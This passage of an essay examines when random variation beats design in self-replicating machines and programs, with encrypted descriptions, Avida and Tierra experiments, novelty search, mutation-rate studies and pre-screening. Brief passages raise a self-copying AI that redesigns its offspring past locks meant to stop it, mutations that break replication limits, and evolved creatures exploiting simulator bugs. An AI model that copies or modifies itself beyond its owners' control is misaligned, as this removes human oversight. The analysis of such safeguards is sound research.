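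Encrypting the description avoids this problem. The idea goes back at least to 1991, when a forum user whom Schneider quotes credited it to Merkle, and the Foresight guidelines adopted it. The encryption must let one wrong character scramble the entire decrypted text, whereas some common methods would garble only one character. An altered copy then has only gibberish to build from. On a fitness landscape, the working design becomes a lone spike on a flat plain, with no slopes for selection to climb. As a commenter under *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* pointed out, damage to the decryption routine does not let descendants evolve either, because the machine can no longer read its instructions.

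Another commenter there thought that people would eventually build replicators that evolve anyway. Constant decryption takes time and energy, and a locked machine cannot adapt to pathogens or to a changed environment. Someone replied that making all replicators fragile would prevent the arms race in which they'd need to adapt. That reply depends on there being no unlocked competitors, since a handicap matters little if every replicator has it. A lineage can also stop varying without a lock, as some self-copying language models did in 2026 experiments.

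Errors can pass from one machine to the next without any change in the description. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix's warning that a faulty robot arm might build arms with the same fault from a perfect blueprint. Yudkowsky compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Von Neumann's scheme keeps offspring from inheriting damage to the parent's body only if a damaged constructor either builds correctly or fails. The same can happen in software. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, could insert a hidden feature into every new compiler it produced, even from clean source code.

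Yudkowsky did not expect much evolution from prions. In his example, a fault saves one atom and shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999 seconds. By the formula for sweep times, the fault would take about 3 billion generations, or 100,000 years, to spread through a population of 100,000. But he assumed the size of the saving, and a fault that made the machines leave out an entire device, such as von Neumann's D, could save far more.

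Physical faults might also be rare. Freitas and Merkle quote an estimate that molecular assembly could keep errors to one in a trillion steps, because each step either works or fails and small inaccuracies don't add up. At that rate, if each machine took a billion steps to build, about one in 1,000 would contain a fault.

All these locks protect against accidents, but anyone with the key can decrypt the instructions, edit them, encrypt them again and update the checksum. This hardly mattered for assemblers, which Freitas and Merkle expected to have no intelligence on board. They put the simplest software replicators at 16 to 808 bits. For a mind, they cite a low estimate of a million bits, which the astronomer Carl Sagan had attributed to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, so copying seemed much easier than thinking. But an AI system that copies itself could be both the replicator and the designer.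 A lock against random errors would not stop it from redesigning its offspring unless someone else kept the key.

### Why designed machines break

Even without a lock, most random changes to a designed machine should stop it working. Drexler argued this in a paper whose main points appear in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009). An organism's ancestors had to function and remain competitive after every small, uncoordinated change, so organisms have ended up with structures that tolerate such changes. A machine's designers, by contrast, could change many parts together, and the versions in between only had to make sense on paper.

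This lets designers cross fitness valleys without relying on luck. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* describes a hypothetical machine with quarter-inch pipes, where switching to half-inch pipes takes ten changes to the pipes, fittings, valves, supports and other parts. An engineer can make all ten in one revision of the drawings. Random variation would have to produce them together, because any smaller set leaves parts that do not fit. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance per copy, all ten will occur together in one copy in 10^60.

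The same page disputes part of Drexler's argument. Mutations occur in the machine's description, not in the machine itself, and a description could be so compact that changing one bit widens every pipe, fitting and valve together. Programmers similarly define a buffer size once and refer to it everywhere else. But compactness is not enough, since changing one bit in an ordinary compressed file often ruins it. Small changes to the description must also produce machines that work, and someone has to design the description so that they do.

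Von Neumann wanted his machines to be able to evolve. According to Freitas and Merkle, he recommended that a machine's description list the building steps in order, like a recipe, rather than the parts and how they fit together. A change to an early step can then alter the whole machine, while a change to a late step makes a fine adjustment. Freitas and Merkle want replicators that do not evolve, so they suggest blueprints instead. They also quote Drexler's conclusion that a molecular replicator capable of evolving would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

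People can easily exaggerate how brittle designed things are. One reader of the Futurismic article noticed that some programs still largely work after losing random sections of their source code. Another complained of a double standard, in which an organism passes if it survives and reproduces but a machine has to work perfectly. For replicators, the number of working copies is a fair standard for both organisms and machines. Calcott (2014) uses examples of evolvability in engineering to challenge some of the usual contrasts between engineering and evolution.

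A replicator can copy itself without being able to evolve. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments in Avida, a virtual world of self-copying programs, where a program can be unable to evolve because every possible mutation stops it from reproducing. They suggest that engineers might deliberately design replicators with this property.

For AI systems, the answer depends on which part changes. Deleting a character from the code that runs a language model can easily crash it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, tolerate small changes much better, and engineers routinely round them off to save memory with little loss of performance. An AI system that copied its weights with small random errors would therefore have many working variants, and brittleness would do little to keep it from evolving.

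### Why competition and copying are not enough

Some people expected self-replicating machines to evolve whatever their designers did. Perry Metzger, whom Yudkowsky quotes in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. He thought selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky responded by asking how much selection pressure there would be. If nearly all the copies are identical, the selection term in Price's equation is close to zero, even when competition is intense.

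The effects of selection also have to accumulate over generations. Long-lived stars are more common in the sky than similar stars that soon explode, but new stars do not inherit long lives. Companies compete, die and occasionally spin off new companies, which may resemble their parents a little. But much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied into the new company. If companies hardly resemble their ancestors from four generations back, selection can build on at most about four generations of earlier results. DNA preserves an advantageous mutation for the hundreds of generations it needs to spread, so later mutations can build on it.

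Selection also requires new copies to keep replacing old ones. A nanodevice that doubled its numbers every 1,000 seconds would need fewer than 270 doublings, or about three days, to use up every atom in the visible universe, if it could reach them. That is too few generations for a mutation with a 3% advantage to take over. Once the material runs out, selection can continue only if devices die and release some of it.

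Yudkowsky ends with conditions that are stricter than the usual requirements for natural selection. Characteristics and reproduction must both vary substantially, and the two must stay correlated. Offspring must inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations, and newborns must frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population. If all these conditions hold for many rounds, selection can produce complex adaptations.

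Self-copying programs meet more of these conditions than the nanodevices do. Deleting a program frees its memory at once, so one generation can follow another for as long as the computers run. Digital copying also provides accurate inheritance. If the copying is exact, only variation is missing, and a designer can add it at any time.

A designer can also supply much more information at once than selection can. If one company in eight survives, survival provides three bits of information, whereas Yudkowsky credits human designers with "thousand-bit" changes. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, but selection at three bits per round would need more than 330 rounds to supply them, with accurate inheritance throughout. This comparison overstates design's advantage, because the length of a plan doesn't measure how much of it is right. A 1,000-bit plan that is wrong in every part that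 matters is less informative than the three bits from seeing which companies survive.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that selection can have dramatic results without building anything complex. Suppose a separate circuit stops nanobots from replicating after 20 doublings, when there are about a million of them. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of a mutation that breaks the circuit, there will be about one such mutant by then. Its descendants keep doubling, and after 20 more doublings they are as numerous as all the others. This takes one mutation and one step of selection, so the commenter is right. Yudkowsky's list does not rule this out, because the list is about complex adaptations. Encrypted instructions would make this mutation lethal. Ellery and Eiben suggest treating a limit on the number of generations as a safety-critical function, which engineers could protect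 by storing several copies of the limit and taking a majority vote.

### Can a designer do worse than chance?

In *Intelligent design and genetic algorithms*, the essayist Tim Tyler argues that design should win any contest with evolution. A genetic algorithm is a program that searches by random mutation, recombination and selection. An intelligent designer can run one whenever that is the best method and use something else whenever it isn't, so the designer's best option is at least as good as the genetic algorithm.

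Designers do sometimes use evolutionary search. Ellery and Eiben mention an unpublished project that evolved the chassis of a planetary rover, including the number and size of its wheels, and scored each variant with a computer model of wheels on soil.

Tyler's argument holds when the designer makes the best available choice, but designers do not always do so, and choosing takes time. Tyler points out that a genetic algorithm might solve a problem before the designer has decided how to approach it. Suppose that blind search needs 10,000 trials to find a faster copying routine, and that an engineer needs three hours to work it out. If each trial takes a second, blind search finishes about 13 minutes before the engineer. If each trial takes a minute, it takes about a week. Thinking is worthwhile when it takes less time than the trials it saves. Tyler expects this to be true in all but a tiny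 fraction of cases once machines are intelligent.

A designer with a wrong model can do worse than chance. In Fisher's model, almost half of all very small random changes help, but a designer who is wrong about where the best design lies may propose only harmful changes. Testing would reveal the mistake, but a designer who trusts the wrong model may not test. The designer also uses the same model to decide whether to run a genetic algorithm, so may reject one exactly when it would have helped.

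The designer may also never think of the best option. An engineer who assumes that every file transfer needs a confirmation step will not propose deleting it, but a random edit might disable it. Random variation can produce any small change, though the chance of a particular one is usually low. If 100 million single-character edits are possible and each of the 1,000 programs tries one at random per generation, a particular edit will turn up about once in 100,000 generations. Random edits are useful for finding what designers overlook mainly when trials take very little time and computation, or when someone can narrow down where to look.

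In a 1987 television program that Tyler discusses, the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that it is hard to do much better than trial and error on many complex problems, and that computers can automate the trials. Tyler replies that random changes are usually easy to beat. He describes genetic algorithms as something engineers try when they know little about a problem's structure, and thinks that automated searches often work only on small problems. These searches also require someone to state the goal precisely. If programs are scored only on speed, the winner may be fast code that nobody can understand or maintain. But Tyler bases his verdict on the reputation of genetic algorithms among engineers rather than on measurements, so it is weak evidence about how often random change helps.

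A designer who worries that their model is wrong or that they have overlooked an option can give half the computing power to blind search. If the trials can run in parallel, the combined search takes at most about twice as long as blind search alone, however bad the designer's own ideas are. This guarantee is weaker than Tyler's, but it does not require the designer to choose the right method.

Ellery and Eiben are skeptical about allowing even a little evolution in self-replicating machines. They consider partial control more dangerous than no control because it creates an illusion of control. This is a serious worry for machines on the Moon, which their owner cannot easily replace. But the owner of 1,000 programs can reinstall a clean version, and can run the random half of the search on isolated computers so that the variants cannot copy themselves elsewhere.

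## 1991 to 2011: computer experiments on when random change helps

Experiments with self-copying programs that evolve inside simulated computers provide better evidence about random search than its reputation among engineers, which Tyler relied on. Software can record every mutation in these programs and repeat a run under different conditions. Together with some theory and an example from bacteria, the experiments suggest that random change may help in five situations: when a better design can be reached only through worse ones (a fitness valley), the measure of progress is misleading, copying errors are common, nobody can predict the environment, or the changes can be confined to a few safe places.

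### Tierra and Avida

In 1989 Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos National Laboratory put self-copying programs from the computer game Core War into a simulated computer. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* reports that the programs kept overwriting their neighbors while copying themselves, and that the populations soon died out.

The ecologist Thomas Ray did better with a system called Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explained that almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops a program working. He therefore gave his simulated computer its own language, with only 32 instructions. A jump in this language leads to the nearest matching pattern of code, not to a numbered address, so it can still work after parts of the program have moved. Each program could write only to its own blocks of memory. The programs also could not spread outside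 the simulation, because they were just data to the real computer.

Each run began with one program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself. When the memory was nearly full, the system deleted programs to make room, starting with those that were old or made many errors. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the copying routine and ran a neighbor's instead. Some hosts became immune, and later programs took over the parasites' processors to copy their own code.

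Copying also became more efficient. Ray reported in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that an evolved program of 22 instructions copied itself in 146 steps, against 839 for the original, a 5.75-fold improvement. Another evolved program used "loop unrolling", which saves overhead by copying three instructions on each pass through a loop instead of one. This was hardly a fair test of evolution against design, because Ray had written the original to debug the simulator and called it "not a particularly clever one", and programmers already knew about loop unrolling.

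Programs improved fastest when about one in four mutated in each generation. At two or four times that rate, populations often died out. Different runs also stopped shrinking at different sizes, such as 22, 27 or 30 instructions, however long they ran.

Tierra inspired Avida, which originated at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. To reproduce, an Avida program must allocate memory, copy itself there and split off the copy (*Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, 2015). Experimenters can also give programs extra processor time for doing calculations, so that fitness depends on useful work as well as fast copying. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* argues that Avida programs really evolve, rather than simulating evolution. That seems right, because they copy themselves, vary and compete, although the experimenter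 decides what they compete for.

### Harmful steps toward a better design

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to watch a complicated ability evolve. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program, in which 15 instructions handled copying and 35 did nothing. Copying introduced an average of 0.225 mutations per program. Programs ran faster if they could perform any of nine logic operations on 32-bit strings. The easiest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ.

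After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations could perform EQU. When the experimenters rewarded only EQU, and not the simpler operations, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these populations tested more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Selection could produce EQU only by building on simpler operations that had already been rewarded.

The route to EQU included harmful mutations. In the population the researchers examined most closely, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed the ability to perform NAND, one of the easiest operations, and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this damaged design, but the next mutation in their line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. This is the double-mutant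 route across a fitness valley, with a far larger loss than the 5% in the earlier calculations.

Harmful steps mattered in this way in three of the 23 populations. That may understate their importance, because the researchers tested only the last step before EQU in each population. In *Digital Evolution*, a news feature from 2003, Lenski described a more direct experiment, in which the software tests every mutation before it occurs and then allows or blocks it. Covert, Lenski and colleagues reported in 2013 that populations that could keep harmful mutations reached higher fitness in the long run than populations in which the software blocked them all. A designer who tests each change separately and rejects everything worse than the current version could miss similar gains.

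But a designer who understands logic can write a program that performs EQU without going through harmful intermediate steps. Lenski and colleagues wrote one by hand that takes 19 instructions (it doesn't copy itself), while the evolved programs used a median of 28. Design also helped the evolving populations, because the researchers chose which simpler operations to reward and by how much. Harmful random steps are most useful when nobody understands the problem well enough to design a solution.

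### When the score is misleading

A search can also get stuck when its scoring method favors the wrong candidates. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious score for a robot is how close it finishes to the exit. In the harder of their two mazes, some dead ends run close to the exit, while the correct route first leads away from it. A robot stuck in one of these dead ends therefore scores better than one that has started on the correct route.

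Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit. It keeps an archive of places where earlier robots finished and scores each new robot by how far it ends up from them. If the new robot finishes at x, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places in the archive and the current population, its score is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

As a control, the researchers also chose at random which robots would reproduce. The table gives the number of runs that produced a robot able to reach the exit.

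| Maze | Selection for novelty | Selection for closeness to the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random. Novelty search almost always succeeded, but once robots could leave the maze, it failed nearly as badly as selecting for closeness, because a robot could then finish somewhere new just by heading off in a slightly different direction. In a separate test with a two-legged robot, walkers evolved by novelty search covered an average of 4.04 meters in 15 simulated seconds, against 2.88 meters for those selected for distance.

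All the methods used the same kind of random mutation and differed only in which robots reproduced. Random selection did poorly, so novelty search evidently works by directing the search toward untried behavior. These results support changing what people select for, perhaps more than they support blind variation.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because a score based on a distant goal is less informative about the next step. For example, an owner who scores programs on copying speed might reject one halfway through a rewrite that would make it much faster.

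A designer who has a map of the maze can score robots by the remaining distance along the corridors, so that dead ends no longer score well. Novelty search also needs some design, because someone has to decide which differences count. When Lehman and Stanley counted robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the exit, the success rate fell to 11 of 40. They do not claim that novelty search is generally better, and they suggest using an ordinary objective to refine what it finds. A designer who doubts the chosen measure of progress could therefore keep some variants because they are unusual, even if their scores are low.

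### A lower peak can win

Random change can also affect which of two good designs wins. If copying errors are common, a design on a lower fitness peak may beat one on a higher peak, provided the lower peak is broad enough that most of the design's mutants still work. The usual picture of a fitness landscape assumes that the highest peak wins.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, give a simple model. Let σ be the speed at which a type copies itself and Q the share of its offspring that work. (In Eigen's condition, Q was the share of exact copies. Here it also includes copies with harmless errors.) Type A outgrows type B if

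$$\sigma_A Q_A > \sigma_B Q_B$$

If each copy has μ mutations on average and a share α of mutations are fatal, then Q = e^(−αμ). The slower type wins when

$$\mu > \frac{\ln(\sigma_A/\sigma_B)}{\alpha_A-\alpha_B}$$

Suppose A copies itself 10% faster than B, but 40% of mutations are fatal to A, compared with 20% for B. The two grow equally fast at 0.48 mutations per copy. A grows about 8% faster per generation at 0.1 mutations per copy, and B grows about 11% faster at one mutation per copy.

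*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports an experiment on this effect in Avida. From each of 40 ancestors, the researchers evolved two populations, one with a mutation rate four times as high as the other. In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-rate population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the main type from the high-rate population. The researchers then made the two types in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster type won at low rates and the slower type won at high rates. Wilke and Adami add that in two of the pairs, the type that lost at high rates was more than ten times as fast as the winner when there were no mutations.

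The researchers called this "survival of the flattest". *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that the flattest type is simply the fittest at high mutation rates, because robustness is part of fitness. This is correct if fitness means the number of working copies, and the model includes robustness in the product σQ. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* found a similar trend in neural networks, where the share of lethal mutations fell as the population evolved. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* found that the crossover rate also depends on population size.

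A designer's best response is often to remove the errors. A majority vote among several stored versions makes almost every copy exact, and the faster type wins again. So the experiment doesn't show that a designer should introduce errors into a population that has none.

Designers may still want robustness for other reasons, since machines, operating systems and input data also change. They can test for it by making random changes to copies and counting how many still work, and those changes don't have to enter the population. If some errors are unavoidable, the designer should compare versions by their growth with those errors included, not by the speed of an undamaged copy.

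### Hedging when nobody can forecast

Suppose that in each generation of a self-replicating program, either memory or processor time is plentiful, with equal probability. Conditions are the same for every copy in that generation. One version of the program is good at using memory, and the other is good at using processor time. Each version's number of copies is multiplied by 2 in the conditions that suit it and by 0.4 in the others.

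The average of 2 and 0.4 is 1.2, so it may seem that either version should do well on its own. But growth multiplies from one generation to the next, and a good generation followed by a bad one leaves only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as many copies. Typical growth per generation is the geometric mean

$$\sqrt{2\times0.4}\approx0.89$$

If half of 100 generations are good, the lineage shrinks by a factor of about 70,000. The average over all possible histories still grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, but only because a few very lucky histories end with enormous numbers of copies. Any single lineage will probably die out.

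A lineage with equal numbers of both versions multiplies by 1.2 in every generation, whatever the conditions, because half of it doubles and the other half shrinks to 40% of its size. To keep growing at this rate, it has to restore the even split each generation. If each new copy has an equal chance of becoming either version, the split stays close to even without any coordination. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. In 1966 the ecologist Dan Cohen analyzed a classic case, desert plants whose seeds do not all germinate in the same year, so that one drought cannot kill them all.

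Bet-hedging helps only when all copies face the same conditions. If each machine had its own independent conditions, about half of the copies of any version would be well placed in every generation. A large lineage of one version would then also grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation, so mixing versions would add nothing.

Now suppose a designer can forecast the conditions and makes every copy the version that suits the forecast. If the forecast is right in a share p of generations, this beats the even mix when

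$$2^p\times0.4^{1-p}>1.2, \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{\ln3}{\ln5}\approx0.68$$

A designer who is right 60% of the time would therefore do worse than the even mix by matching every copy to the forecast, since the lineage would grow by a factor of only about 1.05 per generation. It would be better to match only some of the copies. In this example, the best share is 1.5p − 0.25, where p is the forecast's accuracy. At 60% accuracy that is 65% of the copies, and the lineage grows by a factor of about 1.22 per generation, slightly faster than with the even mix. Any forecast better than a coin toss is useful in this way, and above about 83% accuracy the designer should match every copy to it.

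The designer also doesn't need randomness to make the mix. The owner of 1,000 programs can install one version on 650 machines and the other on 350. Random choice is useful when copies cannot communicate and nobody can assign their roles. If a program can detect the conditions and switch in time, it doubles every generation and has no reason to hedge. Hedging is most useful when conditions change without warning and switching is slow.

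### Random switches in a few places

Some bacteria confine frequent random change to the genes where it is useful. Moxon and colleagues described these genes in *Adaptive evolution of highly mutable loci in pathogenic bacteria* (1994) and called them contingency loci. Many of them control cell-surface molecules that a host's immune system can learn to recognize.

These genes contain short stretches of DNA repeated many times in a row. The cell's copying machinery easily slips on these stretches and adds or drops a repeat. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so if the repeated unit is four letters long, one extra repeat shifts the reading of everything after it and usually turns the gene off. A later slip can turn it back on. A gene may switch this way about once in every 100 to 10,000 cell divisions, while the rest of the genome mutates far less often. Ten such genes can give 2^10,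 or 1,024, on-off combinations, so a large population nearly always includes some cells with a different surface.

This is controlled drift, except that natural selection set the limits instead of a person. It lets copies vary without breaking. For example, a program of a million characters might have 20 on/off settings that work in any combination. If each setting flips at random in one copy in 1,000, about 2% of copies will have a changed setting and none will be broken. If every character changed at the same rate, each copy would contain about 1,000 errors. Experimenters in 2026 also tried confining mutations in language models.

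The arrangement requires knowledge of which places are safe and useful to vary. Bacteria acquired that knowledge through a long history of selection, and a designer has to supply it in some other way. With only ten settings, though, a designer could probably do without random switching. A designer with 1,000 machines could try nearly all 1,024 combinations in one generation and keep the best.

That plan works less well against an opponent that adapts. If bacteria changed their surface molecules in a fixed order, an immune system that learned the order would be ready for the next change. A designer facing such an opponent may do best to choose at random, since the opponent can exploit any pattern. Parasites can also make variation more valuable over longer periods. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) found in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* that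 digital organisms that evolved alongside parasites could develop more complex traits and genomes that were better at evolving.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if a search method does better than average on one class of problems, it does correspondingly worse on others. This seems to make comparing design with random variation pointless.

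Take a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores. A problem f gives every design a score. A search method a chooses which design to test next on the basis of the scores so far, and never tests the same design twice. Let d be the list of scores it has seen after m tests. For any two methods a and b, and any list d,

$$\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a)=\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,b)$$

where the sum covers every possible problem. So if all problems are equally likely, any two methods have the same chance of seeing any given list of scores. The reason is that in such a world, the scores of tested designs carry no information about the rest. Careful reasoning about what to test next is then no better than picking at random. Neither is evolution, which relies on good designs having good neighbors.

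The result also holds for some smaller sets of problems. Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If each problem in a set is equally likely, all methods perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any problem's scores among the designs always produces a problem that is also in the set.

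The set of all problems in which exactly one of N designs works meets the condition. Every method needs (N + 1)/2 tests on average to find that design. A population with an encrypted description faces a problem close to this.

Very few sets of problems meet the condition. With eight designs and two possible scores, there are 256 problems, which can form about 10^77 non-empty sets. Only 511 of those sets are closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint also argue that the kinds of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition. For instance, shuffling the copying speeds of all possible programs would produce mostly problems in which a program's speed had nothing to do with its code, and nobody has to solve such problems.

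*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes a related argument about learning to classify data. If simpler patterns are more likely than complicated ones, some methods do better than others on average. A pattern is simple in this sense if a short program can generate it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that nearly all sequences lack a description much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. So an average over all problems is almost entirely an average over problems with no pattern to find.

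The theorem does not settle whether design or random change is better at improving programs, because that problem has structure both can use. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready conclude that beating random search requires knowledge of the particular problem. This favors a designer who has such knowledge and gives one who lacks it reason to test more and trust the model less.

### Why selection sets the wrong mutation rate

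Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested whether programs could evolve the right amount of random change by themselves. They used Avida, with populations of 3,600 programs, each 100 instructions long. They first ran populations at 15 fixed rates, from one mutation per 100,000 copies to ten mutations per copy, for about 15,000 generations. The best final fitness came at about 4.6 mutations per copy, a rate at which fewer than 1% of copies are exact.

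The researchers then let the mutation rate itself mutate and pass to offspring. It always evolved to far below the best fixed rate, even in populations that started at ten mutations per copy and passed through the best rate on the way down. Fitness roughly doubled with each new logic operation a program could perform. In populations held at the best fixed rate, fitness rose by the equivalent of about 48 doublings. In those with evolving rates, it rose by about 15 doublings from the high starting rate and four from a low one.

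Selection lowered the mutation rate because harmful mutations do damage immediately, while rare improvements come later. In direct competition, programs that never mutated eliminated otherwise identical programs that mutated at the best long-term rate. This happened in all 50 trials, always in fewer than 40 generations. The winners could not improve, but no competitors remained to overtake them.

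Clune and colleagues suspected that fitness valleys were responsible, so they built simple landscapes where they could control the valley's width. With no valley or a narrow one, the mutation rate evolved close to the best value. With wider valleys it fell far below, even though a wider valley made a higher rate more useful. In one set of 250 contests on a landscape with a wide valley, the lineage with the best rate won 149 times against a lineage with a quarter of that rate and lost 24 times, and the rest were undecided after 300 generations. When one of its members started on the far side of the valley, the lineage with the best rate won 242 times and never lost. So the best rate is at risk while its lineage waits for an improvement. Every new wait gives a lower rate another chance to take over, and a lower rate makes the next wait longer.

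Selection can favor higher mutation rates. Clune and colleagues mention experiments in which this happened in new or changing environments. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a model by Earl and Deem in which selection favored larger mutational changes when the environment changed faster or by a larger amount. According to *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations*, the best rate depends on the environment, the effects of mutations, the resources that accurate copying requires, the population size and the speed of reproduction.

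The best rate also depends on how long the owner will wait. In the first Avida experiment, the lowest rate gave the highest fitness for the first 50 generations. A rate of about 2.2 mutations per copy was then best until around generation 230, and a rate of 4.6 was best after that. An owner who expects an engineer to deliver an improvement the same day may have no use for the rate that is best in the long term.

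Clune and colleagues expect that, for complex problems, a high fixed mutation rate will often work better than one that evolves. Someone who wants the long-term benefits of random change therefore has to choose the rate and keep it out of the programs' inherited code. Otherwise, lineages that mutate less are likely to take over before the benefits appear.

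## 1996 to 2026: testing variants in a model before building them

Programs with high mutation rates tend to lose to programs with lower ones, because their damaged copies take up places in the population. A system's owner can avoid this by testing every edit in a simulation or predictive model and installing only the best, so that damaged copies never enter the population. This is called pre-screening. A model might rank a million variants in the time it takes to try 100 on real machines. But models make mistakes, so the owner has to choose between judging a few variants accurately and judging many roughly.

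### How accurate does the model have to be?

Suppose that the real performance of the variants follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the model's scores have a correlation ρ with real performance. A correlation of 1 means that the scores are perfect, and 0 means that they are useless. If a variant scores s standard deviations above average, its real performance will on average be ρσs above average. Among N variants, the best score is typically E(N) standard deviations above average, where E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Picking the variant with the best score therefore gains

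$$G = \rho\,\sigma\,E(N)$$

With 100 accurate real tests, ρ is 1 and E(100) is 2.51, so the gain is 2.51σ. With a million simulated tests, E(1,000,000) is 4.86, so the gain is 4.86ρσ. Simulation alone gives the larger gain if ρ is above 2.51/4.86, or about 0.52.

A ρ of 0.52 is not a demanding standard. For two variants picked at random, the chance that the model ranks the better one higher is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is about 67% when ρ is 0.52. So a model that misranks about one pair in three can still beat 100 perfect tests, provided that testing a variant in the model takes 1/10,000 of the resources of a perfect test. If it takes a tenth, ρ has to be above 0.77. If it takes a millionth, 0.44 is enough.

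E(N) grows very slowly, so improving the model's accuracy soon helps more than simulating more variants. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as simulating 200 million variants instead of one million. This may partly explain why developing drugs became more expensive despite huge scientific and technological gains. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Screening molecules faster does little good if the screen is bad at predicting which ones will help patients.

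The formula measures gains from the average variant, not from the current version. If the average random edit makes a program worse by 2σ, the best of 100 real tests is only 0.51σ better than the program the owner already has. A million simulated edits with ρ = 0.4 would produce a winner slightly worse than the current program. A designer whose proposals are on average no worse than the current version keeps the whole gain, so good proposals and good screening add to each other. (Random edits to code are also not normally distributed, since many of them crash the program. The formula fits better after a quick check has removed those.)

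### Simulating many and testing a few

The owner does not have to choose one method. Suppose the model scores a million variants and the owner then runs accurate tests on the 100 with the highest scores. The scores of these finalists average 3.96 standard deviations above the mean, so their real performance averages 3.96ρσ. They still differ in whatever the model failed to predict, which has a standard deviation of σ√(1−ρ²), and the real tests find the best of 100 within that spread. The total gain is roughly

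$$\sigma\left(3.96\,\rho + 2.51\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right)$$

| Correlation of scores with performance | 100 real tests only | A million simulated, top one installed | A million simulated, top 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5σ | 1.5σ | 3.6σ |
| 0.5 | 2.5σ | 2.4σ | 4.2σ |
| 0.7 | 2.5σ | 3.4σ | 4.6σ |

A model that is a poor substitute for real tests is still well worth using to choose which variants to test. With ρ = 0.5, testing only the model's top ten variants gains about 3.6σ, much more than testing 100 variants without a model.

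*DrugGym* simulates a drug-discovery program. With a budget of 200 molecules, the program succeeded 7% of the time without scoring and 73% of the time when a model scored 20 molecules for every one tested. The extra scoring helped most early on. No real molecules were involved, so these figures depend on how much error *DrugGym* assumes in the scoring model.

### Why the winner disappoints

A high score can come from good performance or from an error in the model that favors the variant, and the highest-scoring variant usually benefits from both. With ρ = 0.5, the winner among a million variants is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in real performance and 4.2 above the mean in the part of the score unrelated to performance. An owner who takes the scores at face value will therefore nearly always overestimate the winner.

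If real performance and the model's errors are both normally distributed, a larger search still never hurts, because both grow in the same proportion. It can hurt if the model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose one variant in 100,000 triggers a bug in the simulator and gets an absurdly high score. Someone who simulates 100 variants will probably never see one, but someone who simulates a million will see about ten, all at the top of the list, and will install one of them. Real tests of the top 100 would expose those ten and still leave 90 good candidates.

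Such bugs turn up in practice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes how Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming in virtual creatures. The simulator used a crude method of calculating motion that was adequate for ordinary movements, but the creatures evolved ways to exploit its errors. After the errors were patched, they evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Evolutionary search is thus a good way to find bugs in a simulator, if someone examines the winning variants.

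A model also becomes less helpful as the candidates become more alike, so a simulator that easily separates good designs from bad ones may be of little use for choosing between two good ones. For example, if ρ is 0.9 across all million variants, ρ is only about 0.43 among the 100 with the highest scores.

### An antenna and a circuit

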